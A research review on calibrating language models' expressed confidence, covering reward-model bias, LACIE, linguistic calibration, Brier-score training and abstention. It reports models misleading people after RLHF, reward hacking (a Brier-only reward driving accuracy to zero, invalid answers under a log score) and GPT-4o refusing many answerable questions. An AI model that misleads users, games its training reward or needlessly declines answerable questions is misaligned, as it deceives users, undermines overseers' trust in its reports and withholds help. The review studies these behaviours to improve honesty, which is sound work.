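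Tests that change only the expressed confidence avoid this problem. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added either a high confidence score (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3) to the end of the same responses. The reward models they tested consistently preferred the high score, whether annotators had originally chosen or rejected the response. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a similar bias against uncertainty expressed in words. Reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer began with a hedge.

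The gap in the annotators' choices was only about half a percentage point for hedges, but training can magnify small differences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models can turn slight patterns in their training data into preferences that people don't share. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which lists overconfidence among the known biases of reward models, warns that removing one bias can shift the pressure of training onto another. In September 2026, *BiasReducer* still treated confidence, length and flattery as biases to correct in reward models. Companies rarely publish the reward models behind their chatbots, so it is unclear how strongly the bias toward confidence affects the newest ones.

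RLHF can also make wrong answers more persuasive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people a few minutes to judge computer programs and answers to reading questions. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the reading questions and 18.3% for the programs. Approval alone is therefore a poor reward, and a better one must also depend on whether the approved answer was right.

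Better instructions for annotators might correct this. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) includes a scoring guide for judging whether an answer's confidence matches its correctness, and it counts an answer without hedges as confident. Annotators who follow the guide are still scoring the text, not its effect on a reader.

### LACIE's speaker and listener

In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) made the listener's reaction part of the training. They took 10,000 trivia questions and had a speaker model, Mistral-7B, answer each question ten times, in a sentence or two. A program compared each answer with the correct one. A listener model, also Mistral-7B, then gave the probability that it would accept the answer.

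The researchers told the listener to pretend it knew nothing about the world and to judge only how confident the answer sounded. They also removed the answer from the text, because the listener otherwise tended to accept answers it would have given itself. They counted an answer as accepted if the listener's probability of accepting it was above 0.66, the median in the training data.

Each answer was therefore right or wrong, and accepted or rejected. The researchers ranked the four outcomes as follows:

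$$U(\text{right, accepted}) = U(\text{wrong, rejected}) > U(\text{right, rejected}) > U(\text{wrong, accepted})$$

Here $U$ is the value of an outcome. The worst outcome is a wrong answer that the listener believes.

Suppose the question is which country has the longest coastline, which is Canada. These are four invented answers, with invented probabilities of acceptance:

| Answer | Probability | Outcome |
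|---|---|---|
| A. "It's Canada, because of all its Arctic islands." | 0.85 | Right, accepted |
| B. "Definitely Indonesia. I learned this at school." | 0.90 | Wrong, accepted |
| C. "Perhaps Norway, but I'm guessing." | 0.15 | Wrong, rejected |
| D. "It might be Canada. I'm not sure." | 0.40 | Right, rejected |

Answers A and B form one training pair. A is preferred because B was wrong, even though the listener liked B slightly more. Direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model, uses this pair to make the model more likely to write A and less likely to write B. C and D are also preferred to B, and A to D. A and C are equally good, so they don't form a pair.

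The remaining pair is odd because C, a hesitant wrong answer, ranks above D, a hesitant right one, on the grounds that the listener was correct to reject the wrong answer. The ranking rewards agreement between confidence and correctness even where a user would prefer to hear the right answer. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking may not match what users want in every setting.

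Another weakness is that the ranking checks only the final answer. If a model gives the right answer and adds an invented memory of learning it at school, the listener may be more likely to accept the answer, in which case training will favour the invention.

### What LACIE changed

The researchers tested three models on 1,000 new questions, with the same listener as in training. These are the results for two of them, in versions without chat training. "Correctness only" means the model was trained to favor right answers over wrong ones, regardless of how the listener reacted.

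| | AUC | ECE | Accepted answers that were right | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral-7B** | | | | |
| Untrained | 0.54 | 0.15 | 56% | 0.8% |
| Correctness only | 0.58 | 0.16 | 63% | 8.9% |
| LACIE | 0.74 | 0.12 | 69% | 25.3% |
| **Llama 3 70B** | | | | |
| Untrained | 0.53 | 0.27 | 58% | 12.9% |
| Correctness only | 0.65 | 0.21 | 78% | 12.2% |
| LACIE | 0.80 | 0.14 | 84% | 32.8% |

LACIE helped the listener tell right answers from wrong ones better than training on correctness alone did. The gain was smaller for the chat version of Llama 3 70B, whose AUC rose from 0.61 to 0.70.

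LACIE also led the models to say "I don't know" much more often, although the training data contained no such answers. Mistral abstained on about 253 of the 1,000 questions. Before training, it had answered about a third of these correctly, so it gave up roughly 84 right answers and avoided 169 wrong ones. When it answered, it was right about as often as before (60% against 59%). The rise from 56% to 69% in the share of accepted answers that were right therefore came mainly from the wording, not greater knowledge.

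The test used the same listener as the training, so the models may have learned what worked on Mistral and not on people. The researchers therefore ran a small human test with 100 questions, half of which the untrained Mistral had answered correctly. Five people accepted or rejected answers from both the trained and untrained versions of the model, which were presented as a teammate's answers. The analysis excluded answers that the participants already knew.

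| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Mistral | 31 of 37 (84%) | 32 of 42 (76%) | 8 |
| LACIE | 30 of 37 (81%) | 17 of 41 (41%) | 40 |

Listeners accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones. A general warning would have made them accept fewer of both. Their share of correct decisions rose from 52% to 69%.

It is less clear that people responded to better wording, because the 41 "wrong answers" may include abstentions. If LACIE abstained at its usual rate, about 20 of the 41 were some form of "I don't know", which people would naturally reject. They would then have accepted 17 of the other 21, or about 80%, which is no better than before. By this rough estimate, the whole benefit could have come from abstention. Abstention would still help users, but a developer could probably achieve it more simply.

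Five people are also too few to represent users in general. The researchers told them not to look anything up and gave them a scoring scheme that ranked the four outcomes in the same order as the training did. Someone who cared more about missing a right answer might have found the LACIE model less useful.

When asked the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the trained model answered "December", claimed 100% confidence and added, "Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that people may find this tone off-putting.

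A search found no follow-ups from 2025 or 2026 that tested LACIE on human listeners. *ConfTuner* (2025), which presents a rival method, retested LACIE automatically on five sets of questions. The average AUC was lower with LACIE than without it for a Llama model (0.51 against 0.57) and a Qwen model (0.53 against 0.55), and slightly higher for Ministral (0.53 against 0.52). These scores measure the confidence that the models expressed, whereas LACIE trains for the impression made on a listener, so the test did not quite match LACIE's aim. The results still cast doubt on how well the method carries over to other models and questions.

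### Rewarding text that helps readers forecast

LACIE gives each short answer a single verdict, which doesn't suit a paragraph that mixes certain and doubtful claims. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs that help a reader judge the likelihood of different answers to a related question.

The first stage taught Llama to express confidence. The researchers used another AI model, Claude 2.0, to turn trivia questions into requests for a paragraph, such as one about the classic novel whose young hero hides in an apple barrel on a ship. Llama wrote eight paragraphs for each request, and Claude combined them into one summary, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If seven of the eight named *Treasure Island*, the summary might give that answer a likelihood of about 88%. The researchers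 then trained Llama on 10,000 of these summaries to write paragraphs with confidence statements directly.

The second stage used reinforcement learning. Llama wrote a paragraph, and a simulated reader used it to assign probabilities to possible answers to the original question. The main part of the reward was

$$R = \log f(x,z)_y$$

where $x$ is the question, $z$ is the paragraph, and $f(x,z)_y$ is the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer $y$. If the reader gave the correct answer 90%, the reward was −0.11. At 50% it was −0.69, and at 5% it was −3.00, so confidently misleading the reader was very costly.

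This reward is highest on average when the reader's confidence matches the model's chance of being right. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model's preferred one is right 60% of the time. If a paragraph leads the reader to give that answer 95%, the average reward is −1.23. If it conveys 60%, the average is −0.67, the best possible. Writing "I don't know" and leaving the reader at 50% gives a slightly worse −0.69, because even a weak preference between the answers is useful.

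The reader estimated each answer's probability separately, so the probabilities could add up to more than 100%. The model could then have earned a perfect reward by making every answer seem certain, so the researchers subtracted a penalty that grew as the total moved away from 100%.

The training used language models as readers, with no people involved. Claude produced the first forecasts, and the researchers used them to train two smaller models that could do the reading more cheaply. One extracted the possible answers from a paragraph, and the other estimated the probability of each.

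Human readers took part only in the final evaluation, which covered 1,008 trivia questions. The comparison model had learned to give accurate answers but had not learned to express confidence.

| | Accuracy, human readers | ECE, human readers | ECE, simulated readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for accuracy | 59.6% | 0.404 | 0.367 |
| First stage only | 57.4% | 0.163 | 0.166 |
| Both stages | 60.1% | 0.116 | 0.108 |

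Calibration improved greatly without a loss of accuracy, but most of the improvement came from the first stage, which involved no reader. Rewarding the model for its effect on a reader reduced the ECE for human readers by a further 0.047, a much smaller but probably real gain.

The large gap between the first row and the others also depends on how readers interpreted the plain paragraphs. The researchers asked readers to take the text literally, so they treated a paragraph with no hedges as expressing 100% confidence. The comparison model's ECE is therefore its error rate (100% minus 59.6%). Ordinary users don't believe everything a chatbot writes, so their calibration would probably be better.

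The human readers were more like annotators than users making up their minds. They had the correct answer so they could mark whether the paragraph's most likely answer matched it. After two qualifying rounds, the researchers chose 15 people, then removed five whose judgments no longer agreed well with Claude's. This may have removed careless workers, but it also made the remaining people more like the simulated reader. The close match between the last two columns is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

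Even so, human readers' confidence judgments about the final model's paragraphs correlated less with those of the simulated reader, Claude (0.63), than with each other (0.89 in a small sample).

With simulated readers, the model also did better than the comparison model on subjects outside its training, though not always well. On biomedical questions, the ECE fell from 0.620 to 0.342, which is still poor. The method also improved calibration in short biographies, where the model had to express confidence in many claims. In a biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, it wrote that it was "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland". The hedge was sensible, but Byrne was born in South Africa, so a reader who took it literally would have considered only the wrong countries.

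### When people don't react like the simulated listener

Both methods use simulated listeners because training requires far more judgments than researchers could easily collect from people. The model therefore learns to express doubt in ways that work on simulated listeners but may not work on people.

The simulation in LACIE is especially simple. The listener is instructed to accept answers that sound confident and reject the others, rather than to predict what a person would do. People also consider the subject, what they already know and how reliable the model has been so far. They may not even take a hedge as a sign of doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* points out that people also hedge to be polite, particularly to someone of higher status. For example, a teacher who writes "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" may be quite sure that the student did.

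Listeners also differ. Rathi and colleagues found that people rely on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, so a model trained with an English-speaking listener might not hedge strongly enough for Japanese users. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and Yu, 2026) allows for such differences by treating a phrase like "probably" as a range of probabilities that readers might perceive, instead of a single number. The method rewrites a model's answers after it has produced them. It improved calibration by up to 58% on questions like those it was designed with, but this result came from benchmarks, not a test of what users did.

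Band and colleagues avoid some of the ambiguity because their model often states percentages, such as "75%", which a simulated reader can easily extract from a sentence. But the interviews about confidence labels suggest that users don't all understand percentages the same way. The researchers say that future work should compare how people and models interpret vaguer phrases.

A listener trained on real human reactions might be more accurate. In the survey by Vafa and colleagues, a small model trained on people's responses predicted how their beliefs would change better than GPT-4 did. Researchers could collect people's decisions about hedged and unhedged answers in the same way, train a listener on them, and then test the resulting chatbot on different people. They would still need questions with known answers, since a listener may accept a wrong answer. This is one reason both methods used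 trivia questions.

### Training on what people expect a model to know

A simulated listener reacts to an answer the model has already written, so it doesn't affect which questions people bring to the model. People choose those questions based on what they think the model can do. A developer could also train a model so that its successes and failures better fit those expectations. Vafa and colleagues suggest researching ways to bring models closer to how people generalize, but a search found no language model trained on human expectations of competence to make its failures easier to predict.

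The most closely related work may be that of Bansal and colleagues on backward compatibility. Besides running the game with Marvin, they proposed a training penalty for new errors in an updated classifier. The penalty protects what users have learned about the old version, but it doesn't make that version's errors easier to learn.

Training on expectations could use a predictor of human beliefs like the one Vafa and colleagues built. After the model answered one question, the predictor would estimate how likely people were to trust it on another. Training could then put most weight on errors where people would expect success, such as getting a simple sum wrong after completing a difficult proof. The model would learn to answer such questions correctly or, failing that, to express doubt.

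A reward for meeting expectations would have to penalize the loss of right answers, because a model can also become more predictable by getting worse. If the stronger model in the calculus example stopped answering multivariable questions, its user would no longer overestimate it but would lose ten right answers.

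## Training a model to report its chance of being right

A model trained on a simulated listener's reactions can only be as good as the simulation. Developers can avoid that problem by having the model state the percent chance that its answer is right, then checking that figure against whether it was. This requires only questions with known answers, but it doesn't show how users will act on the percentage.

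In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) reported what they believed was the first model to state calibrated confidence in its own answers in ordinary language. They gave the largest version of GPT-3, which was poor at arithmetic, about 100 kinds of addition and subtraction question and measured how often it was right on each kind. They then trained it on about 10,000 examples to state that rate as its confidence. If GPT-3 got 61% of one kind right, it learned to say "61%" for every question of that kind.

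These labels were crude, because questions of the same kind are not equally hard. Lin and colleagues note that "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low confidence label just because GPT-3 fails most two-digit multiplications. They considered reinforcement learning with a suitable scoring rule more principled, but their simpler method was easier to run with OpenAI's tools. Later researchers adopted the scoring-rule approach.

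### How the Brier score rewards honest confidence

The rule that most of them chose is the Brier score, which dates from weather forecasting in 1950. If a model states confidence $q$, and $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty is $(q-a)^2$. When the true chance of being right is $p$, the average penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The model can't change the first term on the right by stating a different confidence. The second is zero only when $q$ equals $p$, so the lowest penalty comes from stating the true chance. The square is essential, as these average penalties show for an answer with a 60% chance of being right:

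| Stated confidence | Brier score | Plain difference between $q$ and $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If a model were scored on the plain difference between its stated chance of being right and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), it would do best by claiming to be certain. The Brier score squares that difference, which makes honest reporting give the best average score. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

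The Brier score also reflects discrimination. In the example of the model with 70 right answers out of 100, the user who rated every answer 70% would score 0.21. The user who gave 65% to right answers and 55% to wrong ones would have a lower, and therefore better, score of about 0.18, despite being badly calibrated.

Lin and colleagues tested GPT-3's percentages on two new kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several acceptable answers, such as naming any prime number below 208, the Brier score was 0.220, compared with 0.341 for stating the same percentage every time. On multiplication and division, the trained model scored 0.155, no better than the constant percentage (0.153) and worse than the untrained model's token probabilities (0.104). Lin and colleagues concluded that the training carried over reasonably well to both sets, but the second result is hard to call a success. They did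 not test whether people used the percentages well.

### Why ordinary grading encourages guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a chance $p$ of being right therefore earns $p$ points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this reward for guessing is a main reason why models continue to make up facts. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

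Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model is certain to get 60 right but has a 10% chance of getting each of the others right. If it abstains on those 40, it scores 60 and makes no errors. If it guesses, it averages 64 right answers and 36 errors. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank the guessing version higher.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why a model has so many facts to guess at. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work one out from the others. They prove that after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text, its error rate on such facts should be at least about the share that appeared only once in that text. If 20% of the birthdays appeared only once, we should expect errors on at least 20% of birthdays. A finished chatbot need not make these errors, because later training can teach it to abstain.

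In a talk on the same work, Vempala (2025) proposed giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a negative score for an error. According to the transcript, the penalty would depend on how confident a model should be before it answers. Under the break-even formula used for the GPT-4 and Alpaca scores, a 3-point penalty makes answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. Kalai and colleagues want the best-known benchmarks to change their scoring, because a few separate tests for made-up facts will not outweigh many that reward guessing. They did not test their argument about incentives on users, and it does not establish how much of the problem comes from benchmarks and how much from annotators who prefer confident answers.

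### ConfTuner: a Brier score for words

A language model states a percentage by writing a token such as "80", not by choosing a point on a scale. *ConfTuner* (2025) adapts the Brier score to this. The model answers a question and then writes "Confidence:", at which point the researchers read the probability $q_i$ that it gives to each percentage $i$ from 0 to 100. The penalty is the average Brier score over those percentages:

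$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i \left(a - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

When an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 if the model writes "60" and 0.33 if it writes "90". A model that is equally likely to write either has an average penalty of 0.285. Always writing "60" would lower that to 0.24, so training pushes the model towards the percentage closest to the true chance of being right. Unlike the arithmetic method, this training doesn't require anyone to estimate that chance first.

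The researchers trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions usually require several steps of reasoning. With one answer per question, training took four minutes on four graphics processors. In the table below, the "unfamiliar" columns average the results on four other sets, which cover trivia, school mathematics, common misconceptions and questions with unstated reasoning steps. Each cell shows the scores before and after training.

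| | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, unfamiliar | AUC, HotpotQA | AUC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.69 → 0.72 | 0.60 → 0.68 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 | 0.52 → 0.79 | 0.52 → 0.65 |

Llama's results on HotpotQA show why both measures are necessary. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell nearly to zero, but its AUC, which measures discrimination, rose only from 0.69 to 0.74. Most of the improvement in calibration came from lowering confidence that had been too high everywhere, much as a general warning would. Ministral's percentages on HotpotQA, by contrast, also became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

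In the same paper, LACIE, the listener-based method, raised the average AUC for all three models when they gave their confidence as percentages, though by less than ConfTuner did. For Llama, the average was 0.59 without training, 0.62 with LACIE and 0.67 with ConfTuner. LACIE's poor AUCs in the retest came from a test in which models had to say "high", "medium" or "low".

Training on percentages also affected how the model expressed uncertainty in words. When the researchers asked the trained Llama to express its uncertainty in its own words, it wrote phrases such as "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken." GPT-4o estimated the confidence each phrase implied, and its estimates had an average AUC of 0.68, up from 0.62 before training. The study did not test how people would interpret the phrases.

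The percentages may also be useful when no person reads them. In one test, the researchers sent the answers with the lowest confidence to GPT-4o for correction. For the same number of corrections, the final accuracy on HotpotQA was up to 9.3% higher when they used the trained Llama's percentages than when they used the original model's.

### Rewarding right answers and honest confidence together

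Many newer models learn to reason step by step through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. This has the same flaw as right-or-wrong grading. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the Brier score to this reward. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR):

$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36 if the model states 60%, and 0.60 − 0.33 = 0.27 if it states 90%. In general, a model that states the true chance $p$ of being right earns $p^2$ on average. It therefore earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true chance.

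Training needs to reward correct answers as well as calibrated confidence, because a model can get a perfect Brier score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to zero.

The choice of scoring rule also matters. Band and colleagues used a logarithmic score, but they applied it to the probability that a reader gave to the correct answer, so a deliberately wrong answer gained nothing. If we instead add a logarithmic score to the reward for correctness, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns more than an honest attempt when the chance of being right is below about 65%. Damani and colleagues saw this in a small guessing game, where a model trained this way almost always gave an invalid answer. The model trained with the Brier score continued to guess and was right 34.4% of the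 time. But on HotpotQA, the model trained with the logarithmic score did not behave this way and was only slightly worse than the Brier version.

For the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. They removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the training data would include questions the model couldn't answer reliably. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

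| | Accuracy | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| **Six unfamiliar sets** | | | |
| Before training | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR improved both calibration and discrimination with almost no loss of accuracy. The middle rows also support Kalai and colleagues' argument about incentives. When rewarded only for correctness, the model stated at least 90% confidence nearly every time, and its confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its ECE on HotpotQA did fall, but probably because it gave more right answers while remaining just as confident.

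That model even looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, one of the unfamiliar datasets. It always stated a confidence between 85% and 100%, and it happened to get about 90% of those questions right. Damani and colleagues call this a spurious correlation.

A second experiment used 15,000 math problems. RLCR again matched the accuracy of ordinary training (72.7% against 72.9%) and lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. A separate large model, trained only to judge whether the answers were right, did equally well on ECE and better on AUC (0.78 against 0.67). RLCR did slightly better than this model on unfamiliar questions, and it doesn't require running a second model.

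Most of the benefit came from the reward, not from having the model write an analysis of its uncertainty. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. When they had the ordinary model write one, its ECE was still 0.34.

The calibration error on unfamiliar questions may matter most to users because they ask about whatever they like. An ECE of 0.21 means the stated percentages were off by about 20 points on average. RLCR doesn't necessarily work better on newer models. It lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE on HotpotQA from 0.36 to 0.23, a much smaller improvement than Qwen2.5's, though Qwen3-8B's ECE on unfamiliar questions was slightly better, at 0.17.

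No people took part in these tests. The photograph experiment gives some reason to expect that people would benefit, since its participants gained more from a well-calibrated AI than from an overconfident one. But those participants could also rely on their own opinions, and they didn't have to work out which subjects the percentages were reliable in.

### Teaching a model to hedge in words

Users rarely ask for a percentage, so Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, trained a model to hedge in ordinary language. To find out how people read hedges, they first had four commercial models answer 200 factual questions at five levels of confidence. Online workers then rated 10,000 of these sentences from 0 to 100, with five ratings per sentence.

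The researchers then discarded about three quarters of the 50,000 ratings, mostly because those ratings were too far from the average for their level. They kept 1,622 sentences with at least three remaining ratings. This removed ratings from careless workers, but it must also have removed ratings from people who honestly read a phrase differently. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that 30% and 70% could both be reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple."

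With these data they trained a small program to estimate how confident a sentence sounds. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5. They used it to measure how well commercial models hedged on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. These are the AUCs, with abstentions counted as zero confidence:

| | Plain question | Told to hedge when unsure | Told to give a percentage |
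|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |

GPT-5's percentages helped identify which of its answers were right, but its ordinary wording didn't. Claude Sonnet 4's percentages didn't help, but its hedges did when it was told to hedge. A developer therefore can't assume that a format that works for one model will work for another.

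To make Qwen3-8B hedge by default, Tao and colleagues sampled ten of its answers to each of the 200 questions and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. They then trained the model on 8,000 question-answer pairs, with hedges that matched the level of disagreement. On new SimpleQA questions, the AUC for plain questions rose from 0.48 to 0.58, but the ECE barely changed (0.78 to 0.76). On NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, the AUC rose from 0.50 to 0.73 and the ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.28.

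Oddly, the gain was larger on the unfamiliar set, perhaps because SimpleQA was too difficult for such a small model. Another weakness is that the commercial models wrote the training sentences around the correct answers, so Qwen was also trained to state facts it may not have learned before. People rated the sentences used to build the measuring program, but Tao and colleagues did not test whether anyone relied on the trained model more appropriately.

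Yeh and colleagues' rewriting method estimates how likely an answer is to be right, for example from the agreement among 20 sampled answers. It corrects this estimate using questions with known answers, looks up hedges that convey similar confidence, and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. When the estimate came from agreement among answers, the method reduced calibration error by 30% to 62%, even when the correction came from a different set of questions.

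The correction raises or lowers confidence but shouldn't normally change the order of the answers, so any gain in discrimination must come from the initial estimate. Sampling 20 answers also takes a lot of compute. Three small language models stood in for readers throughout, although the researchers checked the models' judgments against ratings Tao and colleagues had collected from people.

### What a model has to report

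All of these methods assume that something inside a model distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. The HotpotQA results suggest that such a signal existed before RLCR. In the model trained only for correctness, the stated percentages had an AUC of 0.50. The average probability of the tokens in its answers had an AUC of 0.72, slightly better than the 0.69 of RLCR's percentages. On familiar questions, the training may have taught the model mainly to report information it already had. On unfamiliar ones, RLCR's percentages did better than the token probabilities (0.68 against 0.60).

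In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked whether models also act on such a signal. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 SimpleQA questions with four options each and recorded the probabilities of its answers. When they added an option to abstain in a second round, GPT-4o was more likely to abstain on questions where its confidence had been low. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or subject matter did.

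To test whether low confidence causes a model to abstain, the researchers changed the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They first measured how its activity differed between questions where it strongly preferred an answer over abstaining and questions where that preference was weak. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model responded to new questions. The abstention rate ranged from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

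This is good evidence that the activity controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence. The researchers defined the activity partly by how much the model preferred answering to abstaining, so it may partly reflect a tendency to abstain that has little to do with the chance of being right. They attribute about two thirds of the effect to shifts in confidence, but their statistical analysis measures confidence by the probabilities of the same options.

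The internal signal may also be inaccurate. Predictions of whether Gemma's answer would be right, based on its activity just before it answered, had an AUC of only 0.59, about the same as for its answer probabilities (0.62). Training Gemma to report that signal honestly would not make the signal more informative. GPT-4o's answer probabilities had an AUC of 0.90, so they gave it a much more informative signal to report.

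GPT-4o's stated confidence was only loosely correlated with its answer probabilities (0.3 to 0.4), but each helped predict when the model would abstain. The stated confidence was less accurate than the probabilities. The confidence a model states in a chat may therefore help predict how it will behave and still be a poor guide to whether its answer is right.

### Training a model to abstain

A developer could also skip the percentage and reward the model for saying "I don't know". Several groups have proposed giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and something in between for abstaining. If abstaining earns 0.5, the model does best by answering only when it has more than a 50% chance of being right.

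Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in this way for comparison. To get percentages from it, they told it never to abstain during the test. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for RLCR, and its AUC was 0.61, compared with 0.69. This is unsurprising, because the reward doesn't distinguish a 55% chance from a 95% chance. The test wasn't designed to measure how many right answers the model would have withheld if it had been free to abstain.

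Kumaran and colleagues give a clear measure of that cost, though they only offered GPT-4o the option and did not train it to abstain:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to answer | 63.7% | 36.3% | 0% |
| Could abstain | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% |

For every 1,000 questions, GPT-4o gave 229 fewer wrong answers but also 337 fewer right ones. When it did answer, it was right 69.1% of the time, only about 5 percentage points more than before. LACIE had a better tradeoff, losing roughly one right answer for every two wrong ones it avoided.

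Some of GPT-4o's caution came from the prompt, which included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although they all had one, and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Models given the same choice varied widely in how often they abstained, from 27% to 82% of the time among the four in the main analysis. The researchers left out a Llama model that abstained only 4% of the time.

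GPT-4o could have chosen much better which questions to decline. It answered 434 questions and got 69% of them right. If it had instead answered the 434 questions on which it was most confident, and its AUC of 0.90 held for these questions, at least 80% of its answers would have been right. The main problem was how it used its confidence, and training might improve that.

Explicit instructions did not solve this. In another round, the researchers told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above a certain threshold. Even with the threshold at 46%, it abstained about half the time when its confidence was 80%. A company that wrote such a rule into its chatbot's instructions would get many more refusals than it intended.

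The abstention tests didn't involve users, so they don't show what people do after a model refuses to answer. A refusal may help someone who then looks the answer up, but it may not help someone who asks a less cautious chatbot instead. The tested models are also older than the leading chatbots of late 2026, so the results don't show how often those chatbots guess when they should abstain.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the work by Kalai and colleagues, divides responses into right answers, errors and abstentions, and treats errors as worse than abstentions. Whether GPT-4o's caution was worthwhile depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If an error cancels out one right answer, GPT-4o scores 27.4 points per 100 questions when it has to answer and 16.6 when it can abstain. If an error cancels out two right answers, it scores higher when it can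 abstain, with 3.2 points compared with −8.9.

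## Pauses, counterarguments and payment for accuracy

People, like models, can say they don't know an answer, even when a chatbot suggests one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still do so when they have AI advice, and whether paying them for accuracy makes them more careful. Other researchers have tried to make people more careful by having them wait or by showing them reasons to doubt the AI's answer.

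### Six questions about films

The 3,132 participants in the five experiments answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely describe online, so that StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, the model they used, would get them wrong. In experiment 1a, people in the AI group could query the model live. In the others, they saw recordings of its wrong answers, on request in experiments 1b, 2 and 3 and automatically in experiment 4.

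In experiments 2, 3 and 4, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining. In experiments 3 and 4, a reminder of these rules accompanied every question.

| Experiment | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
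| 2, flat pay | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, pay for accuracy | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, flat pay | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, pay for accuracy | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, flat pay | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, pay for accuracy | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Only experiment 2 measured confidence. Among people with flat pay, confidence averaged 75.9 out of 100 with the AI and 29.6 without it, although those with the AI gave about a third as many right answers. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports this rise alongside a fall in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%, but that fall comes from experiment 1b. The fall in experiment 2 was smaller, from 17% to 1%, perhaps because having to rate their confidence had already encouraged people to guess.

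The number of right answers fell sharply with the AI, so some people must have abandoned answers that they would have got right. If the AI had only led people to answer questions they would otherwise have skipped, the number would have stayed the same.

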